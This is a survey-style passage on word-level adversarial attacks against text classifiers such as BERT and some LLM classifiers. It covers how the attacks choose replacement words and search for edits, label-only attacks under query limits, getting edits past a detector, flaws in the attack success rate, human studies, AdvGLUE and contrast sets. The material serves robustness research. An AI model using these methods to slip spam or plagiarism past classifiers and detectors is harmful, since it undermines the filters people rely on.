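In the original experiments, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from the MR dataset from 86.0% to 11.5%. It changed 16.7% of the words and used 166 queries on average. On IMDb reviews, which are about ten times as long, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%. TextFooler changed only 6.1% of the words in these reviews but used 1,134 queries on average.

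Jin and colleagues also tested whether the ranking matters. When they chose words at random and changed the same share of each text, BERT still labelled 68.3% of the MR reviews correctly. Yoo and colleagues found a much smaller effect on the same dataset. With synonyms from a dictionary, their attack succeeded 54.0% of the time when it ranked words by deletion and 53.4% when it took them in random order. The results probably differ because Yoo and colleagues let the random version continue through the whole text, and a ranking helps most when the attacker can change only a few words.

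### Where the replacement words come from

Other attacks keep much of TextFooler's design but change the source of candidates, the constraints or the search. The table follows Morris and colleagues' breakdown of these attacks. In their library, all of them also do not replace very common words.

| Attack | Source of replacement words | Main constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Nearby words in adjusted embeddings | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, in order of importance |
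| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | None listed | Greedy, in order of importance |
| BAE | Predictions from BERT | Sentence similarity | Greedy, in order of importance |
| BERT-Attack | Predictions from BERT | Sentence similarity, number of words changed | Greedy, in order of importance |
| Genetic attack | Nearby words in adjusted embeddings | Word similarity, fluency, share of words changed | Genetic algorithm |
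| Particle-swarm attack | Words with matching entries in HowNet | None listed | Particle swarm |

PWWS takes its candidates from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. As Yoo and colleagues describe it, PWWS ranks words by multiplying the effect of hiding each word by the effect of its most damaging synonym, so an important word with no damaging synonym ranks low. The drawback is that PWWS has to test the synonyms of every word before it makes its first edit. Across 15 comparisons, a plain greedy search had a success rate 2.5% higher on average, and PWWS used more queries in eight of them.

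BAE and BERT-Attack get their candidates from a *masked language model*, a network trained to predict missing words from the words around them. BERT is such a model, so an attacker can use one copy of BERT to attack another. The candidates suit the context better than TextFooler's, which come from embeddings that have a single entry for each word, whatever its meaning in the sentence. TextFooler once replaced "shows" with "testify" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other". But a word can suit the context without meaning the same thing. In "The acting is ... and the story moves quickly", "terrible" fits as well as "splendid". BAE and BERT-Attack therefore rely on a sentence-similarity check to reject such candidates.

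Using BERT to suggest replacement words does not necessarily make an attack stronger. Morris and colleagues ran several attacks on a small sentiment classifier with a normal accuracy of 77.3%. BAE, which uses BERT, reduced its accuracy to 25.5%, while TextFooler reduced it to 2.2%. The two attacks also have different constraints, so this comparison doesn't show which source of replacement words is better.

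In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) find substitute words using HowNet, a database that labels each meaning of a word from a fixed set of about 2,000 basic units of meaning. Their attack can swap two words if a meaning of one has the same labels as a meaning of the other. This gave about 11 candidates per word on a set of short film reviews, compared with about three from WordNet. HowNet gave more than 60 candidates for "pie", including "cake", "cheese" and "popcorn", while WordNet gave none. Replacing "pie" with "popcorn" is unlikely to change whether a review is positive, but it could easily change whether one sentence follows from another.

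The set of allowed edits can affect an attack's success rate more than the search method does. Yoo and colleagues ran the same greedy search against BERT on MR reviews with three sets of allowed replacements. It succeeded 20.6% of the time with strict embedding neighbours, 59.4% with WordNet and 78.6% with HowNet. When they kept the strict embedding neighbours and varied the search, all ten methods succeeded between 17.0% and 21.8% of the time. The 17.0% came from a method that ranks words by deletion, as TextFooler does, but TextFooler's published results for BERT on MR correspond to a success rate of about 87%. The main difference seems to be that Yoo and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.9 between a word and its replacement, instead of 0.7, and used a stricter check on the whole sentence.

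This makes many published comparisons hard to interpret. For example, Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler beat the earlier genetic attack, but the two attacks filtered their candidates differently, so the result does not show whether TextFooler searched better or had more edits to choose from.

### Searching for combinations of edits

TextFooler sets the order in which it tries to replace words once and does not update it. A plain greedy search instead tries every replacement for every unchanged word, keeps the best edit and repeats. Beam search, which HotFlip also uses, does the same with several partly edited texts at once.

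A genetic algorithm starts with a population of edited texts, 60 in the version by Alzantot and colleagues. In each round it makes new texts by combining words from two existing ones, favouring those that have lowered the classifier's confidence most. It then picks a random word in each new text and gives it the best available replacement. Combining texts brings together edits that the algorithm found separately.

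Particle-swarm search also keeps 60 edited texts, called particles. It records the best version each particle has reached and the best version overall. In every round, a particle may copy some words from its own best version and some from the overall best. Zang and colleagues set the probabilities so that particles copy mostly from their own best versions in the early rounds and mostly from the overall best later. Random replacements add variety.

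Yoo and colleagues compared these methods while allowing each the same edits. The table gives their results for BERT on Yelp reviews with WordNet synonyms. The number of queries is the average for a successful attack. In the last column, W is the number of words, T is the number of replacements per word, b is the number of texts that beam search keeps, p is the population size and g is the number of rounds.

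| Search method | Success rate | Queries | Growth in queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words ranked by deletion | 54.3% | 238 | W × T |
| Greedy, words ranked as in PWWS | 58.2% | 395 | W × T |
| Plain greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 | W² × T |
| Beam search, keeping eight texts | 67.3% | 9,674 | b × W² × T |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% | 8,257 | g × p × T |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | g × p × W × T |

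The extra queries bring steadily smaller gains. Across all settings except one outlier, particle-swarm search used 6.3 times as many queries as beam search for a success rate only 1.2% higher on average. The genetic algorithm used more queries than beam search in 11 of 15 settings and had a higher success rate in just one. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and a greedy search with ranked words for longer ones, unless the attacker can make a very large number of queries.

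A slower search can also change fewer words. On Yelp reviews with WordNet synonyms, beam search changed 4.5% of the words, while the greedy search that ranks words by deletion changed 9.4%. An attacker who wants the text to look untouched may prefer beam search even when both methods would succeed.

### What the greedy guarantee covers

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, studied when a greedy search provably works well. Suppose the attacker may replace at most m words, and let g(A) be the highest score the classifier can give to the wrong label when the attacker may replace only words in A. Finding the set A of at most m words that maximizes g(A) is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

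The problem becomes easier if each extra replacement helps less as the attacker makes more of them. Formally, g is *submodular* if, for any set A contained in a larger set B and any word w outside B,

g(A ∪ {w}) − g(A) ≥ g(B ∪ {w}) − g(B)

Allowing another replacement never lowers g, because the attacker can leave that word unchanged. If g is also submodular, then by a standard theorem a greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score.

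The invented review shows how this assumption can fail. After "splendid" was in place, changing "quickly" to "rapidly" raised the probability of "negative" from 0.31 to 0.54, an increase of 0.23. Suppose the same change to the original review would have raised it by only 0.05. The first edit would then have made the second more effective, which submodularity rules out.

Lei and colleagues proved submodularity for two simplified kinds of network. The first is a convolutional network that reads the text in non-overlapping windows and whose final weights cannot be negative. The proof leaves out the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities, and applies only to replacements that increase the network's internal scores. The second is a recurrent network with a single hidden unit, positive weights and an activation function that flattens as its input grows. Neither proof covers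 BERT. Yoo and colleagues conjecture from their results that attacks on networks of BERT's type may be approximately submodular, which would help to explain why plain greedy search comes close to beam search.

Even when the guarantee holds, the attack may not produce a wrong label. If the best possible edit gave the wrong label a score of 0.75, the guarantee would ensure a score of only about 0.47, which would be too low to change the prediction if the scores were probabilities and there were two labels. The guarantee applies to plain greedy search, which looks for the best edit at each step, but not to TextFooler, which fixes the order of the words in advance.

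Lei and colleagues got better results by changing several words at a time. Their method uses gradients to choose up to five influential words, then tests combinations of replacements for them. Against a convolutional network on Yelp reviews, it had a success rate of 55.9%, compared with 45.0% for a greedy search that changed one word at a time, and it took about a quarter as long. Part of the advantage came from random noise in the classifier's output, an unusual feature that could hide the effect of a single replacement.

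### Learning the replacements

TextFooler uses the same candidate replacements for every target classifier. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the model that proposes candidates against a particular classifier. It starts with BERT as a masked language model and adjusts only about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters. During training, BERT replaces randomly chosen pieces of text and receives a reward equal to the fall in the classifier's confidence in the true label, so replacements that lower that confidence more become more likely. The finished attack ranks the pieces of a new text by the effect of deleting each one, as TextFooler does, and tries up to 40 learned candidates for each of the top three.

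Chen and colleagues tested RL-ATTACK on BERT classifiers for natural language inference, changing only the hypothesis. On SNLI, accuracy fell to 2.0%, with an average of 13 queries. On the two MultiNLI test sets, it fell to 0.9% and 0.8%, with averages of 15 and 16 queries. Chen and colleagues also report that, on the first MultiNLI set, BERT-Attack left accuracy at 7.9% with 19 queries and TextFooler left it at 9.6% with 78. The TextFooler figures are identical to those Jin and colleagues published in 2019, so TextFooler was probably not rerun on the same copy of BERT.

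The low query counts exclude the queries that RL-ATTACK makes during training, so they cover only the queries for each new text, after the attacker has already had extensive access to the target. Inference hypotheses are also very short, about eight words on average in SNLI, so ranking their words takes few queries. Much of the attack's strength was there before training, since an untrained version reduced accuracy to 5.7% on SNLI, and to 3.0% and 2.1% on MultiNLI.

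The reward in this experiment also gave no weight to preserving meaning, and the attack had no explicit grammar check. One edit replaced the full stop at the end of "people." with a "g", producing "peopleg". Before the edit, BERT predicted with 92% confidence that the hypothesis followed from the premise. Afterwards, it labelled the pair neutral. This kind of edit is more like a character-level attack than a synonym substitution.

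### Attacks that see only the label

All the searches described so far depend on confidence scores. An attacker who saw only the label could not tell that "splendid" had helped in the invented review. Ranking words by deletion would also fail for most texts, since removing a single word rarely changes the label.

Label-only attacks usually work in the opposite direction. They first replace words at random until the label changes, which often leaves a heavily edited text. They then improve the edit by restoring original words or finding closer synonyms, while checking that the label stays wrong.

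The repairs take many queries. Services often charge for each one, and a long run of nearly identical texts may expose the attacker. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, therefore set strict limits of 50, 100 or 150 queries per text for MR reviews and 400, 700 or 1,000 for the much longer IMDb reviews. These limits include the queries for the random start.

Their attack, LBA, saves queries by judging most of an edit's merits before submitting it. It picks one of the words that the random start changed, swaps in another synonym and scores the resulting text x′ by

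π(x′) = A(x′) × Q(x′, x)

Q measures quality, with half the weight on how few words differ from the original and the rest on sentence similarity, grammar and fluency. A is higher for positions where the word had often been changed when the label was wrong. LBA accepts each edit with a probability that it calculates by comparing π(x′) with the current text's score and adjusting for sentence similarity. It is more likely to accept better edits, but it sometimes accepts a worse one, which helps it avoid getting stuck. It queries the classifier only about the edits it accepts. Whenever the label is still wrong, LBA tries to restore more of the original words.

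With 50 queries per text, LBA and three other recent label-only attacks each succeeded on 90.7% of the MR reviews that BERT had classified correctly. The rates are identical because all four attacks use the same random start. LBA made smaller edits, changing 14.0% of the words, while the other three changed between 21.6% and 25.2%. On IMDb reviews with 400 queries, LBA changed 4.2% of the words, and the others changed at least 14.1%.

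TextFooler succeeded on only 13.7% of the MR reviews within 50 queries, even with access to the confidence scores. It uses one query per word before it tries any replacements, which takes about 20 of the 50 on an average review. With 150 queries, its success rate rose to 73.2%. A low query limit can therefore make an attack look weak, and the classifier look robust, because the search was cut off before it finished.

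The label-only attacks have a different problem, because a random start can change a text's meaning. Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label reviews that LBA had edited within the middle query limit. They gave the original label to 90.6% of the IMDb reviews but only 70.4% of the much shorter MR reviews. Some of BERT's apparent errors on MR were therefore probably correct, because the edits had changed the opinion the review expressed.

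### Language models as classifiers

An attacker can also target a general-purpose language model instructed to label texts. Such a model often replies with just the label, so label-only attacks suit it well. Guo and colleagues attacked LLaMA 2 and Vicuna, two open models with seven billion parameters each, and a version of GPT-4o mini. The table compares these models with BERT under the lowest query limits, 50 for MR and 200 for Yelp.

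| Classifier | Success rate on MR | Words LBA changed, MR | Success rate on Yelp | Words LBA changed, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.7% | 14.0% | 97.1% | 8.2% |
| LLaMA 2 | 89.6% | 14.9% | 63.1% | 12.9% |
| Vicuna | 96.6% | 11.4% | 74.7% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.7% | 19.8% | 50.7% | 22.3% |

All three language models were harder to fool than BERT on the longer Yelp reviews, but only GPT-4o mini was clearly harder to fool on MR. The attack still changed GPT-4o mini's label on about half of the Yelp reviews. It had to replace more than a fifth of the words to do this, and the volunteers labelled only texts made to fool BERT, so the true success rate against GPT-4o mini could be much lower. None of the three was a leading model in 2026, so these results are weak evidence of how the strongest current models would do.

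Guo and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the texts that LBA had made to fool BERT within the lowest query limits. GPT-4o's accuracy was 94.7% on the edited Yelp reviews, compared with 98.4% on the originals, and 91.9% on the edited IMDb reviews, compared with 93.3%. Most of the edits that fooled BERT on long reviews therefore had no effect on GPT-4o. On MR, its accuracy fell from 91.5% to 66.2%. The edits may have fooled GPT-4o too, but the volunteers scored similarly on MR, which suggests that many of the edited reviews had become ambiguous or changed in meaning.

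## Whether successful attacks keep the true label

The *attack success rate* is the share of correctly classified texts for which an attack finds an edit that makes the model wrong. Let C be the set of texts that the model classifies correctly, and let x′ be the attack's final edit of a text x. Papers usually calculate the rate as

attack success rate = (number of texts x in C with f(x′) ≠ O(x)) / (number of texts in C)

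where f is again the model's label and O the true label. Papers that report accuracy before and after an attack give the same information. TextFooler's results for BERT on MR reviews, for example, give (86.0 − 11.5) / 86.0 = 86.6%.

The formula compares the model's answer with the true label of the original text, not of the edited one. This matters when an edit changes the true label, as some probably do. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) quotes a review that calls a film a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative. The formula counts this as a successful attack, though many readers would also call the edited review negative.

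If there are only two labels and an edit reverses the true one, the model's new answer can be correct but still count as a mistake. Even a perfect classifier could therefore have an attack success rate well above zero. The search makes this problem worse because it keeps trying edits until the model's answer changes, and reversing the true label is one of the surest ways to change a good model's answer. If the attack's constraints allow such edits, they may account for a larger share of a more accurate model's apparent failures.

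*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls the attack success rate "fundamentally flawed" as a measure of an attack because it hides how well the attack's similarity check works, which only people can judge directly.

### Asking people about edited texts

Morris and colleagues took 100 successful edits for each combination of attack and dataset, and showed each edit next to its original to ten crowd workers. The workers rated their agreement that the changes "preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues wanted an average of at least 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. Earlier studies had often asked how "similar" the two texts were, which favours these attacks because two sentences that differ by one word look similar even if they mean opposite things.

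Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's constraints until the workers agreed that its edits kept the meaning. Agreement required a similarity of at least 0.9 between a word and its replacement, and at least 0.98 between the original text and the edited one. Morris and colleagues also added a grammar checker. The table shows the results for attacks on BERT. The workers did not rate the two inference datasets.

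| Dataset | Meaning rating, original constraints | Meaning rating, tightened constraints | Success rate, original constraints | Success rate, tightened constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The limit on word similarity reduced the success rate the most. Removing it raised the rate on Yelp back up to 74.6%, while removing the limit on sentence similarity raised it to 22.9% and removing the grammar checker raised it only to 5.8%. A better search only slightly offset the tighter constraints. On MR, under the same constraints, the genetic algorithm succeeded 12.0% of the time, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's greedy search, and it used over 160 times as many queries.

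The experiment shows that most of TextFooler's success depended on edits that its designers' own standard, preserving the meaning, should probably have excluded. It does not show that around 80% of the successes changed the true label, because the workers judged meaning, and an edit can change a text's meaning without changing its label, as when a reviewer complains about the popcorn instead of the pie. A strict threshold also throws out some good edits. The workers often disagreed, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most common answer. Some label-preserving edits still worked. For example, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" changed BERT's label.

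Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested whether people still give attacked reviews their true label. They ran nine word-level attacks on sentiment classifiers and surveyed 378 people. In the first part of the survey, each person labelled five edited and five original reviews as positive or negative, in random order and without seeing two versions of the same review. Participants labelled 88.78% of the original reviews correctly, but only 71.86% of the edited ones.

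Dyrmishi and colleagues report that participants would put 28.14% of the edited reviews in a different class. But this figure includes ordinary errors, since participants also mislabelled 11.22% of the originals. If all the extra errors came from reviews whose verdict had reversed, and people read those as reliably as any others, then by a rough calculation about 22% of the edited reviews had changed label. If the extra errors came instead from reviews so garbled that people had to guess, about 44% had lost any clear label. The edited reviews probably include some of both kinds.

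The attacks differed greatly:

| Attack | Edited reviews that participants labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% |
| CLARE | 55.4% |
| Particle-swarm attack | 63.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
| PWWS | 74.8% |
| Faster version of the genetic attack | 84.2% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| Kuleshov and colleagues' attack | 86.8% |
| Improved genetic attack | 87.5% |
| No attack (original reviews) | 88.8% |

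For the four attacks above 80%, the difference from the original reviews was not statistically significant. BAE and CLARE were barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Like BERT-Attack, both use a masked language model, which suggests words that fit the context but may not keep the meaning.

TextFooler's 85.9% can be compatible with its poor ratings from Morris and colleagues, because a review can lose much of its content and still sound favourable. Dyrmishi and colleagues found the same contrast within their own survey, where participants who saw TextFooler's edits next to the originals rated how well the meaning survived at only 2.47 out of 4. The survey tested only sentiment, on texts of up to 50 words, so labels may not survive as well in other tasks. In natural language inference, the label depends on exactly what each sentence claims, so a small change in meaning is more likely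 to change it.

### What AdvGLUE threw away

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) tried to build a test set containing only valid attacks. They applied 14 attack methods to five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, and discarded around 90% of the automatically generated examples. The details of the filtering do not support the abstract's claim that around 90% of the examples either changed the meaning or misled people as well.

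The first filter, which was automatic, kept only examples that fooled all three models Wang and colleagues used to build the set: BERT, a related model called RoBERTa, and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. It also removed word-level edits that changed more than 15% of the words. Together, these rules removed 60–80% of the examples. An edit that fooled BERT but not RoBERTa was removed even though it may have been valid.

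Five crowd workers then labelled each remaining example. Wang and colleagues kept an example only if at least four workers agreed and the majority chose the original label. About 30–40% of the remaining examples failed because the workers disagreed, and about 20–30% because the label had changed. If both percentages refer to all the examples that reached the workers, label changes account for 4–12% of everything the attacks generated. Still, more than half of the examples the workers judged were unusable. The automatic filter may have raised that share, because an edit that changes the true label is likely to change all three models' answers.

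TextBugger, which Wang and colleagues set up to make only misspellings, gave the best results. On MultiNLI, its success rate fell from 69.4% to 8.9% after filtering, while TextFooler's fell from 61.5% to 1.6%. The workers also agreed much more about TextBugger's examples. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, TextBugger's film-review examples scored 0.50 before the human filter, compared with 0.20 for TextFooler's.

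The examples that survived were still hard for models. A large version of BERT averaged 85.8 on the ordinary GLUE tasks and 33.7 on AdvGLUE, which also includes some examples written by people. DeBERTa, the best of the ten models tested, fell from 92.7 to 60.9. Many valid attacks therefore exist, but these scores overstate how common they are, because Wang and colleagues chose generated examples that fooled several models at once.

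### A corrected success rate

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, built the missing check into the measure. They also assumed that any sensible system would have a detector, a second classifier that labels each incoming text "real" or "attack". Let D(x′) be the detector's answer. Under their corrected rate, an attack on a text x in C succeeds only if

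f(x′) ≠ O(x), O(x′) = O(x) and D(x′) = real

The first condition is the old definition of success, the second requires the true label to stay the same, and the third requires the edit to get past the detector. A detector could bring the corrected rate to zero by flagging everything, so Gupta and colleagues also report how often theirs flagged ordinary texts. It flagged 6.61% of ordinary MultiNLI examples and 0.83% of ordinary news stories from AG News, a four-topic classification dataset.

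They tested TextFooler, PWWS, BAE, TextBugger and DeepWordBug against 19 models from the RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-2, OPT and T5 families, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on MultiNLI and, separately, on AG News, and measured success on 100 examples from each dataset. GPT-4 supplied the true labels of the edited texts. The detector was a BERT model trained on ordinary examples and TextFooler's edits of them.

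The corrected rates were much lower. TextFooler's success rate against GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, fell from 94.9% to 6% on MultiNLI. DeepWordBug's rate fell the least of any attack's on MultiNLI, but still by an average of 51.5 percentage points. On AG News, it fell by 20.3 points.

Gupta and colleagues measured the two causes separately to see why the rates fell. The *label-altering rate* is the share of texts in C for which O(x′) ≠ O(x). On MultiNLI, it averaged about 40% for TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS, and was higher for BAE and lower for DeepWordBug. On AG News, it ranged from 11% to 32%. The rate is probably lower on AG News because a news story has many words that point to its topic, while replacing one word in a short hypothesis can change whether the premise supports it.

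The *defence success rate* is meant to measure how often the detector catches an edit that fooled the model and kept the label. On MultiNLI, the detector caught 40–84% of the edits by attacks it had not seen in training, except BAE's, which it caught less often. On AG News, it caught over 75% of the edits by every attack except BAE. These figures seem to be shares of the valid, successful edits. The printed formula divides by all the texts in C, but that would make the fall of only 20.3 points for DeepWordBug on AG News impossible.

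If TextFooler's average label-altering rate of 40% also held for GPT2-XL, label changes alone would have lowered the attack's success rate from 94.9% to about 55%, and a system without a detector would still have been wrong on about half of the examples. The detector would account for the other 49 points of the fall to 6%. It probably flagged many of the label-changing edits too, so it might have produced most of the fall by itself. The 6% figure therefore reflects the use of a detector trained on the same attack more than it reflects label changes.

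The label-altering rate is uncertain because GPT-4 makes mistakes. Gupta and colleagues estimate its error rate at 10–20%. To check it, one of them labelled 100 edited texts for each of two attacks on each dataset, setting aside those too garbled to label.

| Dataset and attack | Too garbled to label | GPT-4's agreement with the researcher on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, TextFooler | 35% | 80.0% |
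| MultiNLI, DeepWordBug | 17% | 84.3% |
| AG News, TextFooler | 12% | 98.9% |
| AG News, DeepWordBug | 4% | 95.8% |

The estimated error rate of 10–20% for GPT-4 fits MultiNLI, but GPT-4 did considerably better on AG News. Its errors usually make an unchanged label look changed. If GPT-4 mislabels 20% of edited MultiNLI pairs and picks either wrong label equally often, a measured label-altering rate of 40% corresponds to a true rate of about 29%. However, the researcher could not label 35% of TextFooler's MultiNLI pairs at all, and an attack that produces nonsense has not kept the label either. It seems safe to say that a large minority of TextFooler's edits on MultiNLI were invalid, but the exact share is uncertain, especially with only 100 examples and one human judge.

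All 19 models date from 2022 or earlier, and the rates could be different for newer ones.

### What a real attacker needs

Gupta and colleagues have a better case for requiring that the true label stay the same than for their other extra condition. The test looks for mistakes, and a model that gives an edited text its correct label hasn't made one. The requirement also matters to most real attackers. For example, a spammer gains nothing by getting a message past the filter if the edits have removed the advertisement.

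Only some attackers need to escape notice. Morris and colleagues give the example of people sharing illegal copies of a document, whose readers know it has been altered and don't mind as long as they can still read it. A student who has plagiarised an essay needs the edited version to look natural. In a survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants suspected computer alteration in 60.33% of the edited reviews and 21.43% of the originals. That would be a serious problem for the student but wouldn't matter to the people sharing the document. The survey had told participants that a program might have replaced some words, so people reading normally would probably notice less. Dyrmishi and colleagues say that the right criteria depend on the threat model, meaning the assumptions about what the attacker wants and can do.

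A software detector is a different obstacle from a suspicious reader, and an attacker can try to fool it as well as the classifier. The attacks in Gupta and colleagues' experiment searched for edits that fooled the classifier and took no account of the detector, yet BAE's edits often got past it. An attacker who could query both could discard every edit that the detector flags and keep searching. A defender could also strengthen the detector, and Gupta and colleagues suggest training it on both word and character edits. The corrected rate therefore describes one classifier paired with one detector, facing an attacker who doesn't know about the detector. To measure the classifier alone, a tester could still require that each edit keep the true label but drop the requirement that it escape detection.

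Character-level attacks change labels less often than word-level attacks, as the results for DeepWordBug and TextBugger show, because a reader can usually work out the intended word. Li and colleagues' crowd workers gave TextBugger's edited comments their original label almost as often as unedited ones. But misspellings are easy to spot. Gupta and colleagues' detector caught many of DeepWordBug's edits although it was trained only on word replacements, and Dyrmishi and colleagues left character-level attacks out of their survey because people notice them easily and spell-checkers can reverse them. Even if word-level attacks often change the label, misspellings shouldn't be dismissed in a system that doesn't correct them.

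### Measuring the model instead of the attack

An attack's success rate depends on both the attack and the model, so a high rate may reflect a fragile model, loose constraints or a high limit on queries. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that the underlying idea of robustness is also too narrow. Researchers borrowed it from work on images, where a model is robust at a given image if its answer stays the same for every image within a small distance ε. For text, the distance is usually measured between word embeddings.

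La Malfa and Kwiatkowska point out that most points within that distance match no word, so a model can fail the test because of an input that nobody could write. Restricting the test to real words solves this but leaves two other problems. Embeddings can place "good" close to "bad", and the definition then requires the model to ignore a change that reverses the correct label. Replacing words one at a time also covers very little of what people do with language. A model that correctly classifies both "the film was good" and "the movie was good" may still fail on "an enjoyable thriller".

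They propose *semantic robustness* instead. The tester chooses a linguistic rule, such as a way of rephrasing, and applies it to a text to produce a set of new texts. Every new text must still make sense for the task, so a recipe for risotto could not count as a film review. Let p be the model's performance on the original task, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, let p′ be its performance on a new text, and let τ be a small tolerance. The model is semantically robust for that rule and that text if

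average of p′ over the new texts ≥ p − τ

For example, if p = 0.90 and τ = 0.05, the model would need an average of at least 0.85. The tester applies the rule across a test set to assess the model on a whole task.

The rule may change the label. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's negation rule, for example, turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good", and the model must then predict the new label. Semantic robustness therefore covers over-invariance as well as over-sensitivity, whereas the classical definition covers only over-sensitivity. Semantic robustness is also much harder to test. A program can look up neighbouring words, but producing varied and correctly labelled rephrasings takes templates or people to check the results.

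Averaging over rephrasings is also a weaker test than an attack. A model that labels 95 out of 100 rephrasings of a review correctly could pass, but an attacker needs to find only one of the other five. Semantic robustness is therefore better suited to estimating how well a model handles normal variation in language than to protecting a spam filter.

A tester can also run a model-centred evaluation, fixing the type and amount of editing in advance, for example by replacing 5%, 10% and 20% of the words with synonyms, and reporting the model's accuracy at each level. This shows how quickly accuracy falls as the editing increases, and lets the tester compare two models under the same amount of editing. An ordinary attack stops at its first success, so it counts one success whether a model fails after one replacement or ten.

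Limiting the number of words changed does not ensure that a text keeps its true label. Dyrmishi and colleagues compared edits that changed up to 40% of the words. Participants found the more heavily edited texts more suspicious and less clear, but were no more likely to mislabel them. Changing a single word can reverse the true label, so people would have to check the labels even for the most lightly edited texts.

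## How contrast sets are built and scored

Experts write each edit in a contrast set by hand, usually to change the label, and record the new label as they go. With an attack, people have to check the edits afterwards.

### The decision boundary around one example

*Evaluating NLP Models via Contrast Sets* (Gardner et al., 2020) represents texts as points on a plane and draws a small circle around one test example, the pivot. The *local decision boundary* is the part of the true boundary inside this circle, and a model has learned it if the model divides the circle in the same place. Nobody can label every point in the circle, so a contrast set contains only the pivot and a few other points from the circle, mostly on the other side of the boundary.

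There is no agreed way to measure how different two texts are, so experts on the task decide which edits count as small. The edits should keep the original text's misleading clues but change the correct label. A model that relies on those clues will tend to give the same answer to both versions and get one of them wrong.

Let C = {x, x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>k</sub>} be a contrast set with pivot x and k edited versions. With f for the model's label and O for the true label, as before,

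contrast consistency = (number of sets C in which f(z) = O(z) for every z in C) / (number of sets)

*How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) defines consistency the same way and gives an example pair of questions. The first asks which of two plant genera, Marsilea or Brabejum, has more species, and the answer is Marsilea. The second asks which has fewer. A model that always picks the genus named first gets half of such questions right, but its consistency is zero.

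A larger test set from the same source would not expose this kind of rule. *Competency Problems* shows why with a simple model of how people collect data. Suppose there are two labels and a certain word should occur equally often with each. Whenever the word turns up with the first label, the person collecting the data discards the example with probability r. Among the examples that remain, the share in which the word has the second label is on average

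1 / (2 − r)

If r = 0.5, the share is two-thirds however many examples the person collects. A classifier that relies on the word will therefore do just as well on the new test examples as on the old ones.

### Writing the edits

Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's creators first list the phenomena it should test. The creators then choose examples from the test set, called pivots, edit them to target those phenomena, and label the results. The edits should not introduce new kinds of difficulty, because the purpose is to test the original task more thoroughly. Gardner's group followed this procedure for ten datasets, including some for tasks other than classification.

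One of the ten datasets is DROP, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs that require counting, sorting or arithmetic. The crowd workers who wrote the questions had left several shortcuts a model could use. The most common answer to questions beginning "How many" was 2, and questions about the order of two events usually followed the order of the paragraph. Many questions also needed only simple reasoning. Gardner and colleagues therefore made three kinds of edit: adding steps of reasoning, reversing part of a question's meaning (for example, by changing "shortest" to "longest"), and changing the order of events.

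In one DROP paragraph, the Spanish regained Bahia in the spring of 1625 and repulsed the English at Cadiz that autumn. The edited version moves the battle at Cadiz to the previous winter but still mentions it second. The question, which event came first, is unchanged. A model that follows the order of the paragraph will still answer Bahia, which is now wrong.

For IMDb, each edit had to reverse the reviewer's verdict and leave the review coherent and factually consistent. One edit changed a viewer from "extremely tolerant" to "extremely amused" and from feeling "quite sick by the end" to feeling "quite happy by the end". Both versions mention the film's bad review in the newspaper, which might mislead a classifier that relies on negative words.

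In the parsing example, a parser, which is a program that works out how the words in a sentence are linked, has to decide whether a phrase belongs to a verb or a noun. This is in effect a choice between two labels. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", "with forks" belongs to the verb "ate", but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" belongs to the noun "spaghetti". Gardner and colleagues kept the preposition and changed the words after it. For example, they changed "They demanded talks with local US commanders" to "They demanded talks with great urgency", which moves the link from "talks" to "demanded". They made 150 pairs, half moving the link from noun to verb and half from verb to noun.

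Some edits change the label and others preserve it. MATRES is a dataset about which of two events in a news article happened first. One of its sentences says that Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as an astronaut. Moving the "once" clause to the front preserves the order of events, whereas replacing "once" with "before" reverses it. A model that labels all three versions correctly has avoided both over-sensitivity and over-invariance on this example.

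For most of the datasets, writing an edited example took one to three minutes on average, so 1,000 would take roughly 17 to 50 hours. Examples for the parsing task took about 15 minutes each, because few sentences in the test set allowed a natural edit and the annotator had to redo part of the grammatical analysis after each edit. Film reviews took about seven minutes each, probably because they are long. Three people spent about 70 hours on 588 of them.

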